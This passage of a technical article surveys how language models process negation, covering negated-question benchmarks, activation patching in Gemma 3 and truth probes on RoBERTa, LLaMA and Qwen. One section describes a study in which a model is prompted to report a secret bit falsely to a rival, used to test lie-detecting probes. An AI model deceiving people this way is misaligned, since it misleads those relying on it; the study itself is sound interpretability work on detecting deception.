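The other study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, is by Jongwook Yoon and colleagues at Seoul National University. It uses questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city but Madrid is a reasonable answer. The original questions come from six existing datasets on facts, logical reasoning and images. The researchers used rules to negate each one in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which produced 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model used as a judge, rejected 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" added a meaning about time. The final benchmark has 105,048 pairs.

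A pair counts towards a model's result only if the model answers the original question correctly. The researchers then ask the negated question separately and check whether the answer changes and, if so, whether the new answer is of the right type (a city, for instance).

| Model | Original questions correct | Answer changes under negation | New answer is of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
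| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna therefore repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type.

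These rates are high for commercial models, given that two leading models solved a set of logic problems about "not" without error. One difference is that the logic problems made the task clear. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model might still answer "Madrid" because it treats the "not" as a typo. The benchmark can't distinguish that from a failure to process negation, but for open-weight models the internal evidence helps.

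### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues did most of their internal analysis on Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. They started with the questions on which it succeeded, for example by switching from "Madrid" to "Paris". Their main measure is the gap between the two answers:

gap = log P(alternative) − log P(original)

Suppose the gap is −8 for the original question and +2 for the negated one, so "not" moves it by 10. If patching moves the gap from +2 back to −0.5, the patch undoes 2.5 of the 10, or 25% of the effect of "not".

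Activation patching experiments traced how the influence of "not" reaches the final token. Blocking the direct path undid only 1.3% of the effect, so very little of the influence travels directly. "Not" first influences the words that specify what kind of answer the question asks for, such as "the capital of". Patching this path had its largest effect in layers 8 to 11, where it undid 15.1%. The influence then passes to the final token in layers 22 to 25, both from these words and from other words. Patching either path in those layers undid 21.9%.

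Adding "not" to a question shifts the activation at the final token in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The researchers subtracted the activation for each original question from the activation for its negated version, then averaged these differences. At layer 22, the individual differences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.853 with the average, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

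The high similarity isn't enough to show that the shift has to do with negation, because inserting any extra word might produce a consistent shift. The researchers got better evidence by removing the shift. When they subtracted the average difference from the final token's activation at layer 24, Gemma went back to its original answer on 41.8% of negated questions, up from 4.6%. The largest effect they report is 48.6%. They call the direction they subtracted the negation signal.

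The evidence for this signal is weaker in other models. Subtracting it at layer 24 left the share at about 20% in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. Layer 24 may be too late in these models. In Llama, the effect was strongest at layer 13. In a follow-up on factual questions, removing the signal at layer 14 undid 21% of the effect of "not", which agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who found layer 14 to be the important one in the base version of the same model. In a similar follow-up on Qwen, removing the signal at layer 16 undid only 5%.

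The negation signal contains no alternative answer. It changes what later layers do, and Yoon and colleagues describe three such changes in Gemma.

Some attention heads retrieve less of the original answer when a question is negated. In the original question, one head in layer 31 gives 36% of its attention to the words that point to the answer, such as "Spain". In negated questions that the model answers correctly, this falls to 9%, and the head then adds less support for "Madrid".

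Other heads attend more to "the capital of". The logit lens shows that their outputs favour many cities without consistently favouring any particular one. These heads seem to keep the answer within the right category while support for the original answer falls.

A small set of MLP neurons favours particular candidates, such as Paris over other capitals. They tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answer changes, so they seem to supply a default alternative rather than one chosen to differ from the original.

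To test whether these parts matter, the researchers reset them to the values they had in the original question. Resetting five heads undid 21.4% of the effect of "not", compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. Resetting 256 neurons undid 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Resetting both the heads and the neurons undid 35.2%, so these parts contribute, but most of the effect must depend on something else.

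In a separate analysis of the same change, researchers searched the activations for directions that control what type of answer the model gives, and for others that control which answer it gives within a type. They swapped parts of the activations between ordinary questions and optimised the choice of directions until the swap changed the answer as intended. Adding "not" left the activations largely unchanged along the first set of directions but moved them along the second. Within a type, it tended to move them towards the answer the model gave most often to negated questions, whatever the original answer was.

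### Why confident answers survive

Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. Psychological accounts of how people process negation might suggest the opposite. In these accounts, a person often first represents the affirmative claim, then uses it to decide what to rule out. If models worked the same way, one might expect a model that is more confident in "Madrid" to be better at avoiding it.

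This would make sense if "not" works by shifting the balance between answers. Let c be the lead that "Madrid" has over its closest rival in the original question, and k the amount by which "not" reduces that lead. The model repeats "Madrid" whenever c is greater than k. If k is 5, a lead of 3 disappears but a lead of 8 does not. A stronger original answer is harder to overturn because this process doesn't require the model to treat "Madrid" as the answer to exclude.

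The default alternative causes another problem when it is also the original answer. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not some country's capital, it will have particular trouble with "What is not the capital of France?" In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset, models changed their answer less often in such cases.

When Gemma fails and repeats its answer despite the "not", the same changes seem to occur as in successful cases, but more weakly. The layer-31 head still reduced its attention to words like "Spain", but only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the changes that "not" caused in the 256 neurons made Gemma stop giving its original answer in about 41% of failed cases. Strengthening the heads' suppression as well made almost no further difference.

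If strong retrieval of "Madrid" makes the answer hard to overturn, the heads that retrieve it should support it more strongly in the failed cases. The researchers tested this prediction in four models and found no evidence for it. In Gemma 3 4B, the heads supported the answer less strongly in the failed cases, and in the other three models the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The extra support for confident answers must come from elsewhere in the network.

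They also used the account to design a training method. For each question, it calculates target logits by exaggerating the shift that the model already makes:

target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

With β = 1, the target is the model's current output for the negated question. The method raises β, to at most 20, until another answer leads the original one by as much as the original led its closest rival before the question was negated. If "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 8 in the original question and by 2 in the negated one, the shift is 6. For "Paris" to lead by 8, the total shift must be 16, so β is 16/6, or about 2.7. A more confident original answer therefore needs a larger correction.

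After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer for 97% of negated questions on the training dataset, up from 58%, and for 85% on the other five datasets, up from 47%. Its scores on general benchmarks barely fell. The improvement suggests that the existing shift points in the right direction but is mostly too small. However, ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers produced equally high rates, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm this explanation. The new method's main advantage was that it produced more varied answers, while the fine-tuned model kept repeating the same few.

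### Construction or suppression?

Both studies found that "not" first affects the words it applies to, and that the combined information then reaches the final token in the middle layers. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate 2026 study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, describes the same sequence. Like Yoon and colleagues, it also found that models then pay less attention to the subject of the question.

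Researchers disagree about what happens at the end of the route. Zhou and colleagues say that the model mainly constructs a meaning for "not Y", while Yoon and colleagues say that it suppresses the original answer and falls back on a default. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Zhou's prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian" includes the thing to exclude, and many of the phrases in that study have a natural opposite, as "gas" has "solid". Yoon's prompt "What is not the capital of Spain?" leaves out the answer to exclude, Madrid, and "not the capital of Spain" has no opposite, so the model has little to construct beyond "some other city".

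The methods also differ in what they can detect. Zhou and colleagues looked for suppression among the words that an attention output pushes down hardest in negated prompts. If a head stops attending to "Spain", its output supports "Madrid" less, but "Madrid" may not be among those words. Yoon and colleagues compared each negated question with its original, so they could detect this drop in support. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have underestimated suppression.

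The neurons that Yoon and colleagues describe as promoting an alternative answer get much of their effect from suppressing the original one. When the researchers doubled the changes in these neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 on average. The alternative's fell by 1.1, so it became more likely only relative to the original.

Researchers could test whether a model constructs the meaning of "not Y" or falls back on a default alternative by varying Y while keeping the subject the same. If the model constructs the meaning, the words it favours should change when "not in Asia" becomes "not in America", whereas a default would stay the same, even where it is wrong. Yoon and colleagues' results for single categories look more like a default. The published examples of construction ("solid", "America", "inland") come from different subjects, so they fit either account.

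The explanations of failure may also be more similar than they seem. Yoon and colleagues contrast their account with Zhou and colleagues', in which a separate shortcut overrides a correct computation. But a late head that still gives 17% of its attention to "Spain", and so keeps promoting "Madrid", would look like a shortcut head if an experiment switched it off. Neither study tested whether the heads that negation fails to suppress are the ones whose removal improves accuracy. The only model the two studies share is Llama 3.1-8B, and one used the base version while the other used the instruction-trained version. The most detailed evidence for suppression comes from Gemma.

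### The evidence from GPT-2

An earlier attempt to locate negation used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, patched activations from affirmative sentences into negated ones and found the largest effects in layers 4 to 6, particularly in one head in layer 5 and one in layer 4. These are again middle layers, but the effect of the heads is hard to interpret. The researchers score each pair of sentences as

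score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

and count a positive score as a failure. If the target is "France" and the sentences begin "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of", a positive score means that "not" made "France" less likely, which is what it should do.

Disabling the most influential heads raised the average score on the researchers' own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a second dataset of more natural sentences. The study is reasonable evidence that these heads react to "not", but it is weak evidence that they compute its meaning.

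GPT-2 Small may not have much of a negation mechanism. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues report that it performed close to chance on artificial logic problems. They had more success with Gemma-2-27B, which they tested with made-up words so that it couldn't rely on facts it knew. A small set of features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike, and changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusions. Gemma-2-27B is much larger than any model that the two main studies examined internally.

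### Choosing a word and judging a statement

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how a model chooses its next word after prompts that are neither true nor false, so they have no truth value for a probe to find. At the end of a complete statement such as "Madrid is not the capital of Spain.", the model doesn't have to suppress "Madrid" or suggest "Paris". To represent the statement as false, it has to compare the claim about Madrid with its stored information about Spain, and then account for the "not".

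A model could correctly answer "Paris" without representing any claim about Madrid as false. The word "not" might only weaken its retrieval of "Madrid", so that it gives "Paris" as a default.

The negation signal is nearly the same vector whether the question is about Spain or India, and regardless of which answer is correct. It behaves like polarity in the Berlin table, and a linear probe cannot sort both affirmative and negated statements by truth using only association and polarity.

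In later layers, "not" changes which words the attention heads attend to, and the effect of that change depends on the content of the question, so the computation is not purely additive. In principle, this interaction could combine association with polarity to represent whether a statement is true. The patching experiments show that it affects the choice between "Madrid" and "Paris", but they don't measure whether it also produces a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Testing this requires experiments in which the model reads or judges complete statements.

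## Can a model register "not" and still ignore it when representing truth?

Experiments on complete statements suggest that BERT-like models, at least, can register "not" and still ignore it when representing truth. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained probes on RoBERTa, on DeBERTa (a similar model) and on BERTNOT, the version of BERT trained further to change its completions after "not". A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence contained "not". But when they trained a probe to recognise true affirmative statements, it got about three quarters of negated statements wrong.

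The statements came from negated LAMA. These models process a whole sentence at once, so the researchers mostly averaged the vectors of all its tokens instead of using only the last token's vector.

### Detecting "not" and detecting contradictions

After training on 500 sentences, a linear probe on the final layer distinguished negated from affirmative sentences with about 98% accuracy in all three models. To check that the probe was responding to "not" rather than, say, sentence length, the researchers replaced "not" with a meaningless three-character string or with "actually". The altered sentences were still labeled as negated, so a probe that responds only to "not" would get all of them wrong and the untouched affirmative sentences right, for an accuracy of 50%. RoBERTa's probe scored 50% with the string and 53% with "actually". BERTNOT's scored 54% and 81%, so it must have classified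 at least 62% of the "actually" sentences as negated.

The average includes the vector for "not" itself, so the 98% may mean only that this one token is still recognisable at the last layer.

Detecting contradictions is harder. The researchers paired "Germany is a member of NATO" and its negation in all four possible ways, including each sentence with itself. A pair is contradictory when exactly one of its sentences contains "not", so detecting a contradiction requires computing an XOR. Linear probes on the final layer were 94% accurate for RoBERTa, 98% for DeBERTa and 90% for BERTNOT. Probes on the fixed embeddings that enter the first layer were only 50% to 55% accurate, so the models' layers must have combined information from the two sentences.

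The pairs that agree are also exact repetitions, so the probes may have detected only a mismatch in wording rather than a contradiction. The controls gave mixed evidence. With "actually" in place of "not", accuracy fell to around 50%, as expected if a mismatch alone isn't enough. With the three-character string, Singh and colleagues calculate that a fully selective probe would score 62.5%, because it would get the quarter of pairs that never had a "not" right and half of the rest. DeBERTa's probe scored 60%, but RoBERTa's scored 70% and BERTNOT's 79%, so the last two probably responded in part to any odd difference between the sentences. The task also can be done without any facts about NATO.

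### A truth probe that gets negated statements backwards

For the truth experiment, the researchers created false statements by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one that RoBERTa had suggested, as in "Germany is a member of OPEC". They then negated both the true and the false statements. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa probes on statements outside the training set.

| Probe | Training statements | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated |
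|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 affirmative | 78% | 26% |
| Linear | 7,000 affirmative | 82% | 23% |
| Linear | 1,000 negated | 26% | 79% |
| Linear | 1,000 of each | 64% | 64% |
| Linear | 7,000 of each | 68% | 66% |
| Small neural network | 7,000 affirmative | 85% | 19% |
| Small neural network | 7,000 of each | 85% | 85% |

The results for DeBERTa and BERTNOT were close to these.

The probe's 26% accuracy on negated statements is far below the 50% expected by chance. If "not" had scrambled the signal the probe reads, accuracy would have been close to 50%. Truth and association are always opposites in a negated statement, so a probe whose output matches truth 26% of the time matches association 74% of the time, nearly the same as its 78% on affirmative statements. The probe reads whether Germany and NATO are associated, and "not" hardly changes its score.

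The probe trained on negated statements learned the same thing with the sign reversed. It labels a statement true when the names don't belong together, so it fails on affirmative statements to the same degree.

These probes might have missed a truth direction only because their training statements didn't require one. But a linear probe still reached only 64% when its training set included both affirmative and negated statements, and so did require a truth direction.

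### Why a linear probe tops out at 75%

As the four Berlin sentences showed, a linear probe can't sort all four kinds of sentence by truth if a model encodes association and polarity only as separate features. It can get three of the four kinds right, however. For example, the score

association + polarity − 1

is 1 for "Berlin is the capital of Germany", −1 for the France version, and −1 and −3 for the two negated sentences. If positive scores mean "true", the probe is wrong only about "Berlin is not the capital of France". With equal numbers of each kind of sentence, its accuracy is 75%, the most a linear probe can achieve without a feature that already combines association with polarity. The contradiction probes were well above this ceiling, and the truth probes were below it.

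The ceiling is lower when the probe can't read association perfectly. Suppose it reads polarity without error and association with 80% accuracy, roughly as RoBERTa's probes did. The rule above then gets 80% of affirmative statements right. It calls every negated statement false, which is right half the time. The overall accuracy is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%

This is almost exactly the 64% that Singh and colleagues found. They attribute their result to the models encoding polarity and the affirmative statement's truth separately, without using one to adjust the other.

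But the rule predicts 80% accuracy on one polarity and 50% on the other, while RoBERTa's probe got 64% on both. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this mismatch, because the polarity term is the same for every sentence of a given polarity, and only association can separate the true ones from the false ones. If more association raises the score, this helps on affirmative statements and hurts on negated ones. A linear probe with only these two features can therefore beat chance on at most one polarity.

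Training may also not find a rule that gets three of the four kinds right. When the four kinds of sentence are equally common, neither association nor polarity is correlated with truth, so the best-fitting logistic regression gives both a weight of zero. The contradiction probes had this problem on the input codes, where they scored close to 50% instead of 75%.

So something else probably contributed to the 64%. It may have been a weak truth component, which would fit the slight improvement with more training data. The 64% may also have come from averaging over many kinds of facts, if the probe favoured affirmative statements about some and negated statements about others. The experiment shows that RoBERTa's averaged activations have no strong truth direction shared by affirmative and negated statements, but it can't rule out a weak one.

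The small neural network's 85% on both polarities doesn't settle the matter. When trained on affirmative statements alone, the same kind of network read association with 85% accuracy. Combining that with a 98% accurate reading of "not" gives the right answer when both readings are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.02 ≈ 84%

The network therefore did about as well as we would expect if it worked out the XOR itself.

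### Why one polarity is not enough

Truth and association coincide on affirmative statements, so if a researcher trained one probe for truth and another for association using only these statements, the two would have exactly the same weights and accuracy.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game about deception. The prompt gives a model a secret bit (0 or 1), which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same. With rivals, they are opposites. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either. Jayabahu compares the role of ally or rival to polarity, and the argument carries over directly. For any fixed probe, tested on negated statements,

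AUC for truth + AUC for association = 1

because swapping the two labels reverses every comparison. A report that a truth probe has an AUC of 0.2 on negated statements is thus also a report that it detects association with an AUC of 0.8.

The ambiguity can matter a lot in practice. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B with different wordings of the instructions. For one of the wordings, both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080. A researcher could not have told from the ally results which probe would fail.

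Truth can also be separated from association without negation, if we take association more loosely to mean a strong link between two things. Barack Obama has strong links to Chicago, but "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked two models' attention to the subject of each question and measured how much their predictions changed. They used this to divide the models' wrong answers into those that depended heavily on the subject and those that didn't. Probes on Llama-3-8B's last token separated correct answers from errors that didn't depend heavily on the subject with an AUC of 0.93, but from errors that did with an AUC of only 0.69. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63.

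These results resemble RoBERTa's in that the probes seem to follow the strength of a link more than truth. But the wrong answers came from the models themselves. If Llama treated "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, a belief probe ought to score that answer as true, so the low AUC isn't necessarily a fault in the probe. Negated statements are a cleaner test because a model that treats a statement as true, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", should treat its negation as false, whether or not the statement is actually true.

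### Do larger models represent every XOR?

RoBERTa's activations lacked a strong XOR of association and polarity. In a larger model, Llama-2-13B, Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, found XORs that seemed to have no purpose. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) took statements about cities and their negations and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then applied linear probes to the model's layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

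The probes could detect whether a statement was true and, with nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR). It is hard to see why the second piece of information would be useful to a model. Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper about CCS, had suggested that models tend to represent such XORs linearly. Marks ran the experiment to disprove this but ended up agreeing with Shah, while still puzzled about the reason.

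An XOR is not hard to obtain once a model has computed some other combination of the two features. With 1 for present and 0 for absent,

a XOR b = a + b − 2 × (a AND b)

A linear probe that can read a, b and "a AND b" can therefore also read "a XOR b". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study how a single layer can compute the AND of every pair of features if only a few features are present at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on this task. Each neuron responded slightly differently to different combinations of inputs, so a weighted sum of neurons could give any yes/no function of two inputs, including XOR. On this account, XORs can be a by-product of other computations.

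The comments on Marks's post offer further explanations. One is interference. If the attention heads that carry "Alice" also help to carry "not", each feature will look slightly different when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Shah suggested that some XORs are useful, and that a model may need to combine other features with "not" to take "not" into account. Marks found this sensible, but pointed out that it doesn't explain another example, the XOR of whether a text contains "true" and whether it contains "banana".

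Chance is a less likely explanation, because when Marks shuffled Llama's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately but no longer beat the 75% ceiling on the XOR. One commenter objected that a shuffled network lacks the general-purpose representations that training produces, so the test rules out only XORs that arise without training.

Trained transformers can store an XOR in linear form when their task requires it. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a linear probe's accuracy rose from chance to 98.4% between two consecutive layers of a small transformer that had learned an XOR-based rule.

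The evidence that models do this for arbitrary features is more mixed. One commenter tried to repeat the experiment on an unnamed internal model, with "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR, which they could achieve without any XOR feature. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, probes exceeded 75% on the XOR only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

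The strongest version of the claim, that models represent every XOR of every set of features, can't be true. Another commenter gave a proof that the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For n independent features it is at least about 2^(n/2), so Llama-2-13B, which has 5,120 dimensions, can represent all the XORs of at most 24 features. Representing only the XORs of two features takes far fewer dimensions.

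### Why probes generalise at all

If XORs like these were as prominent as the features they come from, linear probes should fail much more often than they do. Suppose a model stores truth as +A or −A along one direction, and the XOR of truth and speaker as +X or −X along another, at right angles to the first. For statements by Alice, we can choose the signs so that the two always agree. A probe that uses the difference between the average true and false activations then gives both directions weight, in proportion to A and X. Its scores are

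Alice: ±(A² + X²)

Bob: ±(A² − X²)

with plus for true statements and minus for false ones. If A and X are equal, every statement by Bob scores zero and the probe is useless. If A is 2 and X is 1, the scores are ±5 for Alice and ±3 for Bob, so the probe still works, with a smaller margin. If X is larger than A, it gets Bob's statements backwards.

Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, which suggests that the XOR of truth and speaker is weak. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" also looked weak in plots of the activations. "Not" showed up along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third greatest, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth on. Newgas gives another reason why probes would tend to learn the simpler feature. In one worked example from the toy network, reading the XOR required weights about 2.4 times as large overall as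 reading a single input, and common training methods penalise large weights. Under some settings, training can favour the XOR instead.

The formula is less reassuring for negation. The XOR of truth and polarity is association, the feature a model retrieves when it connects Germany with NATO, and nothing suggests that this feature is weak. A truth probe trained on affirmative statements will mix truth with association, which is also the starting point of the two-direction account by Bürger and colleagues. RoBERTa's score of 26% on negated statements is what we would expect if association made up by far the larger share of that mix.

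### Telling truth from other XORs

Marks's experiment weakens the case that a model represents truth if it has a linear direction separating true statements from false ones, both affirmative and negated. Such a direction shows that the model has combined association with polarity, but Llama-2-13B also combined "Alice" with "not", and nobody would take that as evidence of a corresponding concept.

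It would therefore be useful to compare truth with XORs that have no obvious use, in the same model and at the same layer. If truth is merely a by-product, it should be about as faint as those XORs. Marks says that truth is among the most prominent features in the activations for the city statements, whereas the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is faint. This favours the view that truth is more than a by-product in Llama-2-13B, though prominence alone doesn't show that later layers use it.

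The other practical problem is that a feature constant across the training set, such as subject matter or language, can still affect a probe through its XOR with truth. Adding negated statements solves this for "not", but not for other features the training statements share. Shah saw the problem as an ordinary case of two features being correlated in training, but Marks thought it was much harder to deal with, because no dataset can vary every feature that a model might combine with truth.

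## Why do truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones?

Truth probes on RoBERTa got negated statements backwards, and training on both affirmative and negated statements did not produce a linear probe that worked well on either. In larger models that generate text, probes trained on affirmative statements also fail on negated ones, but a single direction can separate true from false statements of both kinds. The best available explanation is that these models represent both truth and association. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mix of the two, and the association part gives the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not".

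### A lie detector meets "doesn't"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early truth classifier for a text-generating model, Meta's OPT-6.7B. The classifier was a small neural network that took the model's activation at the end of a statement and output a number between 0 and 1. Their 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so to succeed, the classifier had to find something that true statements share across topics. It did well, but nearly all the statements were affirmative.

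In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on the 60-layer LLaMA-30B, with 10,000 extra statements about capitals. Their version correctly classified between 69% and 97% of statements on new topics, depending on the topic and layer. They then negated some of the statements about facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They saw negation as the simplest extension that a measure of belief should handle, because formal theories of belief usually cover both a claim and its negation.

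The table gives accuracy in percent. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | affirmative, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | affirmative, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | all affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
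| Companies | affirmative, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | affirmative, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies | all affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Probes trained on affirmative statements scored below 50% accuracy in five of the six tests on negated statements. Adding negated statements about the other topic to the training data brought accuracy only to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

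The reversal is only partial, though. Accuracy on the negated facts was 37% to 41%, but a probe that responded only to association, and detected it equally well in negated and affirmative statements, would get about 18% right. So either "not" affected the probe's score or the varied wording of the statements added noise.

The wider training also gave the probes less help with negation than it might seem. The 550 negated statements about companies made up only about 3% of the training data for the test on negated facts. The data also included the affirmative version of every test statement. A neural network that had learned to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to give the same label to the very similar "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The poor results show that these probes didn't find a truth direction, but they are weak evidence that LLaMA-30B didn't have one.

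### Truth, likelihood and association

Marks and Tegmark found the statements used in this dispute confusing, so they wrote simpler ones. One set has 1,496 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. Another has 354 sentences about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'". They made a negated copy of each set by adding "not", and ran all four sets through Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

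A true affirmative sentence about a city is also likely text, so a probe could do well by detecting the probability the model assigns to it rather than its truth. Affirmative sentences alone can't separate the two, but the negated sets help. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a sentence's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
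|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model completes negated sentences much as the models in the completion tests did. After "The city of Paris is not in", it gives France the highest probability of any country. False sentences in these negated sets are therefore usually more likely than true ones. A probe that measured likelihood would do well on affirmative sentences but misclassify most negated ones, so likelihood can't explain a probe that gets both right.

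A probe that fails on negated sentences could still be measuring either likelihood or association, since both would explain the failure. To test the likelihood explanation, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 pieces of ordinary text ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these apart were poor at telling true statements from false ones, so truth probes trained on affirmative statements probably don't mainly detect likelihood.

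Marks and Tegmark's own explanation uses two features. One correlates with truth in both the affirmative and the negated set, and might be truth itself. The other correlates with truth in the affirmative set but has the opposite correlation in the negated set. Their candidate is "close association", in the sense that Beijing is closely associated with China. What a researcher sees depends on which feature is more prominent:

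- If only the truth-like feature is prominent, true and false sentences separate along the same direction in both sets.
- If only association is prominent, they separate along opposite directions.
- If both are prominent, the two sets separate along directions that are at an angle to each other.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in earlier layers, roughly at right angles at layer 12, and aligned in later layers. This fits the third case, which implies that adding negated sentences to the training data should help a probe even though they contain no new facts, because association would no longer predict the labels.

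### Two directions

Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the activation at the end of a statement:

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive direction, and both are the same for every statement.

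The product τp is association. In the Berlin table, truth was association times polarity. Multiplying both sides by polarity gives

truth × polarity = association × polarity² = association

because polarity is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses both τ and p and leaves their product as it was. The t_P term therefore ignores "not" completely, although its name suggests the reverse. The t_G term changes sign.

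| Sentence | τ | p | τp | Activation − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The activations of true and false sentences lie on opposite sides of μ, along t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. If a researcher trains a probe on affirmative sentences by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one, the result is 2(t_G + t_P), and nothing in that result shows that it has two parts.

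We can now work out what such a probe does with negated sentences. Its score, ignoring constants, is the dot product of t_G + t_P with τ(t_G − t_P), which comes to

τ × (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the probe gets negated sentences backwards whenever t_P is longer than t_G. This is the same as the earlier result for statements by Alice and Bob, with association replacing the XOR of truth and speaker.

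The expression is zero exactly when t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P are at right angles, so truth and association are about equally strong at the layer where Marks and Tegmark saw right angles.

For a single topic, the formula always fits the averages, because t_G can be defined as half the sum of the affirmative and negated directions and t_P as half their difference, whatever the two directions are. The empirical claim is that t_G isn't close to zero and that the same two vectors fit many topics. Bürger and colleagues called this pattern universal because they found it in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, which come from two different companies.

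### The two directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Vicidomini measured the directions in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in all four forms, as in the Berlin table, and the facts used for testing were never used for training. At layer 14, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, which means that they were about 115 degrees apart. The results on new facts were:

| Direction | Tested on | AUC | d' |
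|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | affirmative statements | 0.981 | 2.9 |
| Affirmative | negated statements | 0.079 | −2.0 |
| t_G | negated statements | 0.954 | 2.4 |

The affirmative probe almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. The same layer still contained information about their truth, since the direction t_G ranked negated statements almost as well as the affirmative direction ranked affirmative ones.

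The cosine also tells us roughly how strong truth is relative to association. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, then t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P have the same length, and their cosine is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²) = −0.415

Solving this gives |t_G|² ≈ 0.41 × |t_P|², so t_G is about 0.64 times as long as t_P. The orthogonality assumption holds when negated statements are as far apart along their direction as affirmative ones are along theirs. If they aren't, the same cosine implies a ratio between 0.64 and 1.

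Taking t_P to have length 1 and t_G to have length 0.64, and setting μ aside, the Berlin sentences get these scores:

| Sentence | Truth | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | true | 1.41 | 0.41 |
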